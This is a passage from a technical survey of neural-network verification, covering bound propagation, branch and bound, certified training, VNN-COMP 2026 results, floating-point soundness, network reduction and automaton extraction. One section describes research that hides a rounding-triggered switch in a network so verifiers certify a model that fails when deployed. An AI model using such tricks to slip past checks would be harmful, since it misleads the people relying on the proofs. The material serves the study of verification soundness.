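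The same method proves that y₁ is at most 4 in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a property for which intervals gave a false alarm. On that region, y₁ equals x₁ + x₂ + 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Replacing ReLU with its ceiling gives an upper bound of 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1.5, which is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 4.

The choice of λ matters when a neuron's output has a negative weight. For example, y = x + 1 − 2 ReLU(x) has a maximum of 1 on [−1, 1]. DeepPoly always sets λ to 0 or 1, both of which give an upper bound of 2 here, whereas λ = 1/2 gives the exact maximum. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for good bounds by gradient steps, much as training searches for good weights. Every λ from 0 to 1 gives a true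 bound, so a poor search can make the result less precise but not unsound.

### Why verifiers still have to split cases

Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds are all convex, meaning that a description containing two points also contains the straight line between them. Because of this, they cannot prove some true properties. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of x₁ and x₂, so y is at most 1. The neuron's sum z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU maps −1 to 0 and 1 to 1, so any convex description of its output in terms of z must also allow the midpoint, an output of 1/2 at z = 0. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, z is 0, so the description allows y = 1.5 no matter which lines are chosen as bounds.

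A verifier could describe the neuron together with both inputs, but this takes more computation. Verifiers usually treat the two signs of z separately. If z is positive or zero, y equals x₁, and if z is negative, y equals x₂, so y is at most 1 either way. The general procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, and if they are too loose, it picks a neuron whose sum could have either sign, computes new bounds for each sign, and repeats until it has settled every case. Once all signs are fixed, a ReLU network is linear and the remaining problem is easy, so the procedure always ends with a proof or a real counterexample. However, the number of cases may double with each neuron it splits.

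Nobody will probably find a method that always avoids this growth. Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks in 2017 together with Reluplex, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) later gave a more careful proof. The proof of NP-hardness uses a network to encode a standard NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) then outputs 1 for the one assignment that violates this clause and 0 for the other seven, so the sum over all clauses is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. Inputs between 0 and 1 would break the encoding, but a second output can detect them because ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 at both ends and positive in between. A verifier that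 could quickly decide whether some input makes both outputs 0 could therefore quickly solve the NP-hard problem.

The other direction requires a short piece of evidence for every violation. A list of the neurons with positive sums qualifies, because it needs only one bit per neuron and leaves a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve efficiently. For the same reason, the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. The 2021 paper points out that a violating input does not qualify as short evidence unless the length of its digits is limited.

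NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular instances can be easy. One set of test problems in the 2026 competition consists of 100 logic puzzles encoded this way, each with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved all of them.

### Two theorems about intervals

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) proves that for any continuous function there is a network whose interval bounds come as close as desired to the function's true range. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that cannot be proved with intervals. The second theorem seems to contradict the first, which seems to imply that intervals are always sufficient.

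The two theorems are compatible because they fix things in a different order. Wang's theorem starts with a function and a required closeness and shows that a suitable network exists, whereas the theorem by Mirman and colleagues starts with a network and shows that there is a specification on which the analysis fails.

The absolute-value example can illustrate both. A second network, y′ = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), computes the same function on [−1, 1]. Interval analysis gives [0, 2] for the inner sum of the two neurons, [−1, 1] for 1 minus that sum, [0, 1] after the outer ReLU, and [0, 1] for y′. It therefore proves, without splitting the input range, the property it could not prove for the first network. But if x is restricted to [−1/2, 1/2], where the true maximum is 1/2, the inner sum lies in [0, 1] and the interval for y′ is still [0, 1], which is too wide to prove that y′ is at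 most 3/4. An engineer could build a third network for which this bound is provable. For classifiers of three points, however, the impossibility theorem implies that no such rebuilding makes every valid specification provable.

Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the points are chosen before the network. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of on the order of 1/α points, spaced 2 apart, that no network with a single hidden layer can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius. This doesn't contradict Wang either, because Wang's networks can have more layers. Wang also shows that constructing a network with precise interval bounds is inherently hard, so the existence theorem doesn't give engineers a practical way to build one.

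### Training a network to be easy to bound

To find such a network, certified training computes bounds on the outputs over the region around each training example, measures the error of the worst output those bounds allow, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It therefore penalises weights that make the bounds wide, even if the network's real outputs are correct. This favours networks that a verifier can analyse, but it also restricts which functions the network can learn.

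Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues report two accuracy figures for each. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proved that the answer stays correct throughout the region. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one design reached 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy when each colour value could change by 2/255 of its range. When the permitted change was 8/255, the same design reached 57.19% and 35.49%. Requiring robustness over regions four times as wide thus lowered standard accuracy by 26 percentage points.

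Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier runs. A wider version of the first network had a higher standard accuracy, 85.37%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%. For 14.33% of the test images, α,β-CROWN found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 1,000 seconds, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. Some of the apparent loss in robustness may therefore be a limitation of the analysis.

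### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest whose organisers run all verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track in July 2026 had 13 tools and 3,373 tasks, with an average limit of about 2 minutes 20 seconds. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 tasks (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Excluding the 1,080 tasks on sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters, it settled 91%.

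| Networks | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 numbers that encode a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every colour value, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Every colour value, by 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
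| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Every colour value, slightly | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Every colour value, slightly | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives the winner's results for seven of the 24 sets of tasks. In 2017, Reluplex needed more than two days for one of the ACAS Xu properties. Three tools have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

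The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner handled the largest network, VGG16, easily, but some of the VGG16 tasks let only a single pixel vary, and most neurons have a fixed sign over such a small region. The verifier has to split cases on neurons whose sign is not fixed. Relusplitter, a tool that supplied another set of tasks, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons have an undecided sign but its outputs stay the same, which makes the same property harder to prove.

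For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tasks, the proposers first removed the images that simple linear bounds could already verify, so the shares in the table also do not measure how often verification succeeds on a typical image. Kaulen's figures for the six certified classifiers come from complete test sets, on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time for 5% of 60,000 properties. But those networks were specially trained, so the result does not extend to ordinary ones.

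Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 tasks, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. That record is encouraging but does not establish soundness, because the organisers normally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, they aim to require every verifier to output a proof that an independent program can check.

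### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than the image classifiers in the table. An ordinary layer multiplies input-dependent values by constant weights, but a transformer's attention layers also multiply input-dependent values by each other. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

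Liu and colleagues improve the bound on a single product. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and also at most k. Shi and colleagues had always used the same one of two such bounds. At q = 1 and k = 0, where the product is 0, the bound q gives 1 and the bound k gives 0, but at q = 0 and k = 1 the reverse is true. The smaller of the two is always the better bound, but it is not a linear expression, and carrying it through many layers would multiply the cases. Liu and colleagues rewrite it with ReLU, here as q − ReLU(q − k), so that they can reuse the established linear bounds for ReLU. They tested ten transformers that classify text as positive or negative, including the small language model TinyBERT, with 140 tasks each. For most tasks, their bounds were more precise than those of Shi and colleagues but took longer to compute.

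The vision transformers in the table have at most 76,000 parameters because their proposers reduced the number of layers and attention units. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties. ACT reported proofs of all 200, but no other tool reported nearly as many, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. The proposers had also removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the resulting set may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's 77 additional proofs therefore need independent confirmation.

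*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a much larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 50,257 possible next tokens (words or parts of words). It estimates how far the outputs can move when the numbers that encode a text change slightly, then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, tests still found outputs outside the claimed limits. With a factor of 2, none of the 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model exceeded the limits, but the share of certified cases at one perturbation size fell from 54% to 40%. Because the factor was chosen through testing, an untested input could still exceed the limits. The result is useful evidence about a larger transformer, but it lacks the soundness of an over-approximation.

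### Real numbers and deployed code

All these bounds describe a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed code rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result, as Cordeiro and colleagues explained. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) separates two claims that verification papers had often treated as one. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed code can produce.

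Careful interval tools round each lower limit down and each upper limit up, which guarantees that their bounds contain the exact answer. This guarantees that the bounds also contain what the device computes only under certain conditions. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. An interval tool with the same precision and order of operations finds the range [0, 2], which contains both this 0 and the exact answer, 1. But a 64-bit tool has enough digits to find exactly 1, so its bounds exclude the 0 that the 32-bit device computes.

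Szász and colleagues used such a sum to hide a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a neuron whose weights form the sum, and its output determines whether the rest of the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images, each time with the switch set to make the network fail in the precision that the verifier did not use. All ten certified images that the deployed network would misclassify.

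Other switches respond to the order of addition. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then a very large number ω, and then subtracts ω. In this order the result is 512, and an interval tool that follows the order computes exactly 512. If a device starts with ω, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the ten configurations detected this switch. Six also missed an easier version that replaces the ones with smaller fractions, and the paper attributes the other four detections to luck. The hardest switch did not activate in any of the eight combinations of software and hardware tested, but a practically sound verifier would have to cover the possibility that it could activate.

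These networks were built to mislead verifiers, and the experiments do not measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. The danger is greatest when a supplier has reason to deceive the verifier, or when an output lies very close to the limit in the specification. VNN-COMP has had to deal with the second case. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers settled on one version of the software that checks counterexamples, and allowed a counterexample to overrule a proof only if it violated the property without any tolerance. They acknowledge that this makes results reproducible but does not settle what a borderline network computes.

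An analysis can be practically sound when engineers control the deployment. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed output if the device always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard for devices whose order varies. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible alternative.

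### What carries over from classical abstraction

The description is an over-approximation of the real-number network in the classical sense, so a safety proof for the description also holds for that network, and the description can be refined by splitting, as in classical abstraction. The verifier builds the description from the weights alone, and its guarantee covers every input in the region without assuming how likely each one is. This refutes the strong claim that learned components are beyond classical abstraction.

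A proof about the mathematical network carries over to the machine less securely than a proof about the Airbus programs did, because there the C standard and CompCert connected the proof to the machine code. Most deployed networks lack such a connection because nobody has fixed the order of operations.

The result is also harder to reuse. The counter's four remainder classes formed a small model of the whole program, which a verifier could reuse for other questions about remainders. The bounds for a photograph hold only for the region around it, so the verifier has to compute new bounds for each photograph and again after any change to the weights. Choosing the regions is a separate problem, and some researchers doubt that small changes to pixels are the right inputs to study. Even when the regions are right, thousands of proofs about single images do not give an engineer a compact description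 of the network to use in a model of the car. This is one reason to look for a smaller network that can stand in for the original.

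## Replacing a network by a smaller one

A smaller network can stand in for a large one in a proof only if a known relation connects their outputs. Engineers shrink networks to make them run faster or fit on small devices. They may prune a network by deleting weights or neurons that contribute little, or store its weights with fewer digits. In distillation, they train a new, smaller network to reproduce the large one's outputs. They usually judge the result by its accuracy on test examples. But two networks that agree on 10,000 test images may disagree on the next one, so a proof about the small network may be false of the large one. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, conclude that verifying a distilled or pruned network does not help verify the original.

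A proof about the small network applies directly if an engineer deploys that network. If the large network is deployed instead, the method used to shrink it must also establish a relation between the two networks that lets the proof carry over.

### Merging neurons so that the output can only rise

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) turns a network N with one output into a smaller network N̄ such that N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. If N̄ never exceeds a limit c, neither does N. Many specifications can be written as a limit on a single output by adding a few neurons to the end of the network. For example, y₂ exceeds neither y₁ nor y₃ exactly when ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) is at most 0.

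Merging two arbitrary neurons could lower the output, so the method first sorts the neurons by two labels. A neuron is *positive* if all its outgoing weights are positive and *negative* if they are all negative. It is *increasing* if raising its value raises the network's output and *decreasing* if raising its value lowers the output. A typical trained neuron has outgoing weights of both signs, so the method splits it into copies that keep the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing ones. For example, a neuron with outgoing weights 3 and −2 becomes one copy with weight 3 and another with weight −2. The totals passed to the next layer stay the same. The method then works backwards from the output and splits the copies again so that each is either increasing or decreasing. In the worst case, these splits turn every hidden neuron into four.

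Two neurons in the same layer may merge if they share both labels. On each incoming connection, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two original weights if the neurons are increasing, and the smaller if they are decreasing. On each outgoing connection, it takes the sum of the two weights. A merged increasing neuron therefore has a value at least as high as either original, and a merged decreasing neuron has a value no higher than either original. In both cases, merging never lowers the network's output.

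A small example is the network

N = ReLU(a − 2b) + ReLU(4a − b), with a and b between 0 and 1.

Both neurons are positive and increasing. The larger weight on a is 4, the larger weight on b is −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is N̄ = 2 ReLU(4a − b). Both networks reach their maximum at a = 1 and b = 0, where N is 1 + 4 = 5 and N̄ is 8. A verifier can therefore prove that N is at most 9 by examining one neuron instead of two. If the specification is that N is at most 6, the verifier reports a violation at a = 1 and b = 0, where N̄ is 8. But N is 5 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and the method undoes the merge.

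With more neurons, the method has to choose which one to separate. If N also contains ReLU(2a − 3b), merging all three neurons gives 3 ReLU(4a − b), which reaches 12, although the true maximum is 7. Suppose the specification requires the output to be at most 10. Elboher and colleagues compare each original neuron with the merged one at the counterexample, multiply the difference in value by the difference in an incoming weight, and separate the neuron with the largest product. Here that neuron is ReLU(a − 2b), with a product of 3 × 3 = 9. Separating it lowers the maximum to 1 + 8 = 9, which proves the property with two neurons instead of three. Separating ReLU(4a − b) would have lowered the maximum further, to 8, even though its product is 0. The rule is therefore a heuristic, like the one Clarke and colleagues used to split abstract states. Repeated refinement eventually produces a network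 equivalent to the original, so the procedure always terminates if the underlying verifier does.

The inputs to a merged layer must not be negative, because increasing a weight lowers its product with a negative input. For example, at a = 0 and b = −1, N would be 2 + 1 = 3 but N̄ would be only 2, so N̄ would no longer be an over-approximation. Deeper layers always meet this condition because their inputs are the outputs of ReLU neurons. For the first hidden layer, an engineer can shift each input so that its range starts at 0 and adjust the neurons' constants to match.

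### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with Marabou as the underlying verifier. Each network has 310 neurons, including 300 hidden ones, and sorting them by label can raise the hidden count to 1,200 before merging starts. The method can begin drastically, by merging until no hidden layer has more than four neurons, or more cautiously, by stopping as soon as the merged network violates the property on one of several sample inputs. Elboher and colleagues expected the cautious start to work better, but the drastic one was almost always faster. It may need more rounds of refinement, but Marabou can check very small networks quickly. In the runs with a drastic start that finished, the network on which Marabou settled the property had 268.8 neurons on average, 13% fewer than the original.

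They then compared Marabou with and without merging, allowing up to 20 hours per task. The 90 advisory tasks check two properties for each of the 45 networks.

| Specification | Tasks | Solved with merging | Solved by Marabou alone | Median time where both succeeded | Average final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flight advisories | 90 | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s with merging, 63,671 s without | 385 neurons |
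| Robustness to small input changes | 900 | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s with merging, 15.07 s without | 104.4 neurons |

On the advisory tasks, merging neurons made Marabou about 60 times faster at the median, even though the final networks were larger than the original. The number of neurons alone therefore cannot explain the speedup. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

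On the robustness tasks, the final networks were only a third of the original size, but Marabou with merging solved 88 fewer tasks than Marabou alone. Marabou alone also solved every task that was solved with merging. Merging is probably very fast when a coarse network is enough for the proof, and otherwise wastes time on repeated refinement. Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu since then, so these results do not show that merging would speed up a current verifier.

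### Neurons with similar weights

Elboher and colleagues' relation can prove only upper limits on N's output, since N̄ may lie far above N. A small network N̂ whose output always lies within ε of N's can be used to prove both upper and lower limits. To prove that N is at most c, the verifier proves that N̂ is at most c − ε, and lower limits work in the same way. Building N̂ requires groups of neurons in N that behave almost alike.

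Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, looks for these groups in the weights. The paper adapts bisimulation, a classical relation between systems that match each other step by step. A bisimulation of a network divides the neurons of each layer into groups. Two neurons may share a group only if they have the same activation function, the same constant and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

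The individual weights may differ. In one of Prabhakar's examples, one neuron receives the weights 1 and 3 from a group of two neurons, and another receives 2 and 2 from the same group. Both members of the group output the same value v, so both sums are 4v. Replacing each group with a single neuron gives a smaller network with exactly the same outputs. Prabhakar's algorithm finds the smallest network of this kind by starting with large groups and splitting them until the conditions hold.

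Trained weights seldom match exactly, so many networks would hardly shrink if exact matches were required. A δ-bisimulation therefore allows the constants and total weights of neurons in the same group to differ by up to δ. If δ is 0.2, two neurons whose only incoming weights are 0.8 and 1.0 can form a group, and the merged neuron may take either weight. There may no longer be a single best grouping. If a third neuron has weight 1.2, the neuron with weight 1.0 can be grouped with either of the others, but all three cannot form one group.

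After k layers, the outputs of the two networks differ by at most

b((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1).

For ReLU networks, a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest absolute weight, and b grows with δ and with the size of the inputs. (Prabhakar's theorem has 2/a in place of 2a. Chau and colleagues take this to be a misprint, and the steps of the proof support them.) With 100 neurons per layer and weights of up to 0.1, a is 10, and the bound after four layers is 8,421b. The guarantee comes from the weights and doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. But the bound is useful only if δ is tiny, and few neurons are then similar enough to merge.

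### Neurons with similar outputs on sample data

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) compares neurons by their outputs instead of their weights. The method runs the network on sample inputs, records every neuron's outputs, and groups neurons with similar outputs using a standard clustering algorithm. It keeps one neuron from each group and adds the outgoing weights of the others to that neuron's own. For each layer, it searches for the smallest number of groups that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen threshold. The method can find similarities that a comparison of weights misses, because neurons with very different weights may give nearly the same outputs on all realistic inputs.

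LiNNA, Chau and colleagues' tool, can also replace a neuron with a weighted sum of several others. For example, a neuron that outputs ReLU(2a − 2b) always outputs twice as much as one that outputs ReLU(a − b), so LiNNA can delete the first and add twice its outgoing weights to those of the second. Clustering may keep both because their outputs differ. LiNNA's faster version keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most over the samples and calculates the weighted sums that best reproduce the rest.

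On images of handwritten digits and clothing, accuracy stayed fairly stable until LiNNA had removed about 60% of the neurons, but Chau and colleagues did not find the same stability on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For digit networks with 400 or more neurons, LiNNA could remove 80% without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for their implementation of δ-bisimulation. These reductions are much larger than the 13% in the first ACAS Xu experiment. However, Chau and colleagues judged them by the small network's accuracy on test images, which is not enough to transfer a proof.

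Merging neurons that agree on the sample data can change a network's output on other inputs. Suppose a network with two neurons computes y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels a and b, and that a equals b in every sample. The two neurons then have identical outputs on every sample, so DeepAbstract's clustering would group them. Merging adds their outgoing weights, 1 and −1, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. A verifier could prove that this network's output never exceeds 0.5, but the original outputs 1 when a is 1 and b is 0. Comparing weights would have kept the neurons separate, since one depends only on a and the other only on b.

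Both papers give error bounds, but they rest on the sample inputs. For a network with L layers, Chau and colleagues prove that the outputs differ on those inputs by at most

b(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a).

Here b grows with ε, the largest difference on the samples between a removed neuron and its replacement, while a depends on the weights and on how LiNNA redistributes them. If a is 10 and L is 5, the limit is 1,111b. For a finite sample, the theorem is of little use to a verifier, who can run both networks on the same inputs and measure the difference directly. The theorem would cover a whole region if someone proved that ε bounds the difference throughout it, but that proof would require bounds on every removed neuron, so the engineer would still have to analyse the original network.

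Chau and colleagues also measured the errors on new images, after removing 30% of the neurons from a digit network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. For each neuron, they compared the errors on 100 test images with the largest error on the data used to build the smaller network. The test errors were typically much smaller, but for some neurons the largest test error was greater. This is good evidence that the two networks usually behave alike on similar images, but it doesn't limit how far they can differ on other images.

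LiNNA can restore deleted neurons when the small network classifies an image differently from the original. In tests on digit-classification networks that had lost half their neurons, its most thorough method needed to restore a median of only one or two neurons per image. Each repair corrects a known disagreement, but the tool cannot show that no other disagreements remain.

Ashok and colleagues used DeepPoly to transfer some robustness proofs from small networks to the originals, provided that the neurons in each group were similar enough. They report verifying small versions of some networks that were too large to analyse within the time limit, and cutting other verification times from thousands of seconds to hundreds. But this kind of clustering removes far fewer neurons when it has to provide formal error bounds. Ladner and Althoff (2023) note in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction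 for Formal Verification* that 80–90% of the neurons then remain.

### Merging within one input region

Ladner and Althoff use bounds instead of samples to decide which neurons are similar. For a given region of inputs, their method, which they developed for the verifier CORA, calculates an interval that contains each neuron's output. It then groups neurons whose entire intervals lie within a tolerance δ of the same value. It deletes these neurons and adds to the next layer's constants an interval that covers everything they could have contributed.

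*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this step with three hidden neurons whose output ranges are [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and whose outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5. Their combined contribution to the output neuron lies in the interval [−0.55, −0.45]. CORA deletes all three and adds this interval to the output neuron's constant. For each input in the region, the smaller network then produces a set of possible outputs that always contains the original network's output, so a safety proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

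Unlike the method with four labels, which is limited to ReLU, this one also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. For a particular image, many sigmoid neurons output values close to 0 or 1, and neurons that represent neighbouring pixels often have similar values. Much of the network therefore hardly varies over a small region around the image. Ladner and Althoff report that they reduced the number of neurons to a fraction of the original with little loss of precision, and that verification time fell to a similar degree. This is stronger evidence for large, sound reductions than the ACAS Xu results.

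However, the saving depends on the region. A neuron that is almost constant near one photograph may vary widely near another, so the verifier generally has to build a new small network for each specification. Ladner and Althoff describe some cases in which it can reuse one. They construct the small network while verifying the original, rather than beforehand.

### Proofs that another program can check

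Merging adds another step at which a verifier can make a mistake. Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose that a verifier output two proofs, which an independent program can check. The first shows that the small network satisfies the specification, and the second shows that the small network over-approximates the original. Together they imply that the original satisfies the specification.

Marabou can already produce proofs of the first kind for ordinary networks, but CORA's merged networks have intervals as constants. Under the proposal, an engineer can translate them by describing each affected neuron with one inequality for the lower limit and one for the upper, or by adding an input that may take any value in the interval. For the second proof, the checker receives the original network and the small one, and confirms layer by layer that CORA deleted the right weights and computed the right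 intervals. The checker could use exact arithmetic, which would remove rounding errors from the check but not from the deployed network.

Marabou's proofs grow with the number of cases it splits, so a smaller network should lead to a shorter proof. However, in 2025 Elboher, Isac and colleagues described the proposal as work in progress and had yet to implement and evaluate it.

### Why sound reductions are often modest

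Ashok and colleagues and Chau and colleagues both say that networks are harder to shrink than programs because neurons have no inner structure. In a program, a tool can drop one variable, or keep only its remainder modulo 4, and it is clear which part of the state the abstraction leaves out. A neuron outputs a single number, whose meaning depends on the weights around it. Without inner structure to use, abstraction methods look for neurons with similar weights or similar outputs on sample data. Either kind of similarity can show that two neurons are nearly interchangeable, but not that a neuron is irrelevant to the property.

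How much smaller the network can be also depends on how much of the original's behaviour it must preserve. δ-bisimulation, DeepAbstract and LiNNA are designed to preserve the outputs as a whole, so they mainly remove redundancy. Chau and colleagues expect large networks to have a lot of redundancy, because engineers commonly train more neurons than a task needs. But a classical abstraction can also discard information that is not redundant, as when the counter's remainder map discarded the size of x.

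The method of Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz can discard information in this way because it preserves only an upper bound on one output. Chau and colleagues object that the specification then becomes part of the network, so the small network can't be reused for a different question. CORA's reductions are also made for a particular region and specification. So an engineer who wants one small model of a pedestrian detector to answer many questions about the car cannot count on the reductions these methods achieve for a single question.

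## Learning a model from observed behaviour

An engineer can also ignore the weights and infer a model from how the component behaves on many inputs. This works even when a supplier keeps the weights secret, and the model's size depends on the complexity of the behaviour rather than the number of neurons. But the observations cover only the inputs tried. Computer scientists began studying what such observations can establish long before current neural networks existed, starting with finite-state machines.

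### Angluin's algorithm

A finite automaton reads a word one letter at a time, moves to a new state after each letter, and accepts or rejects the word depending on the state it ends in. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular word. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same words as the unknown one. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a word that only one of the two accepts.

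As an example, take a sealed box with a button and a lamp. The lamp is on at the start and again after every third press. A word is a series of presses, and the box accepts it if the lamp is on at the end. L* proceeds as follows:

1. Membership queries show that the lamp is on after no presses and off after one, so the box has at least two states. The lamp is also off after two presses, so there is no reason yet to distinguish two presses from one.
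2. L* proposes an automaton with two states, in which the first press turns the lamp off for good. The equivalence query returns a counterexample, three presses.
3. The counterexample implies that one more press has a different effect after two presses than after one. L* therefore records, for each series, the state of the lamp now and after one more press.

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
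|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | Off |
| 1 | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On |
| 3 | On | Off |

The rows for 0 and 3 presses are identical, so L* correctly proposes a cycle of three states. It assigns two histories to the same state as long as no recorded continuation distinguishes them. These three classes of histories resemble the counter's remainder classes, except that L* found them without reading a program. If every query is answered correctly, L* ends with the smallest automaton that matches the unknown one, and the number of queries grows only polynomially.

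Anyone who can press the button can answer a membership query, but an equivalence query is much harder to answer. If the lamp also went out for good after 1,000 presses, no shorter test would reveal it. Without a known limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests can rule out behaviour like this.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used trained recurrent networks to answer the queries of L*. For a membership query, they run the network on the word. For an equivalence query, they compare the proposed automaton with a second, rough model of the network.

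The second model divides the possible state vectors into classes, beginning with a single class. A program explores the network's steps from its initial state, using one state vector to represent each class, and follows the proposed automaton in parallel. If one class corresponds to two different states of the automaton, at least one of the two models is wrong. The automaton must accept some continuation from one of these states and reject it from the other, so the program adds that continuation to the words that led to the two states and runs the network on both results. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either word, the program gives that word to L* as a counterexample. If they agree on both, the class contains state vectors that behave differently, and the program splits it.

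This loop resembles the refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues, but its rough model is not an over-approximation, because it omits steps that only the other members of a class can take. Every counterexample is genuine, because it has been checked against the network. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence, and Weiss and colleagues state that it does not guarantee agreement with the network. Their comparison also requires the network's internal state vectors, which a supplier who reveals only outputs would not provide.

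On seven small benchmark languages, whose automata have at most five states, the method recovered each automaton in under two seconds. A further 54 experiments used networks trained on randomly generated languages and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 of these, the method produced an automaton for exactly the training language. In one, it stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. An older method, which splits the range of every number in the state vector in half, could not complete an automaton in 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

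A harder test used words with balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can recognise these at every depth, because it would have to count without limit. Each automaton that L* produced was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample typically added one level. After 400 seconds, the automata for two networks had reached depth 8. With random words in place of the second model, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3. The search also found an unbalanced word that one network accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training words.

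Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

For the same network, however, the method failed to produce a usable model. After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training words was close to chance, and the extraction later ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. L* also tolerates no noise, so it must reproduce every irregularity in the network's outputs, which may require many extra states. The method is therefore good at finding networks that have learned the wrong language, but it produces a compact model only when the learned language is simple.

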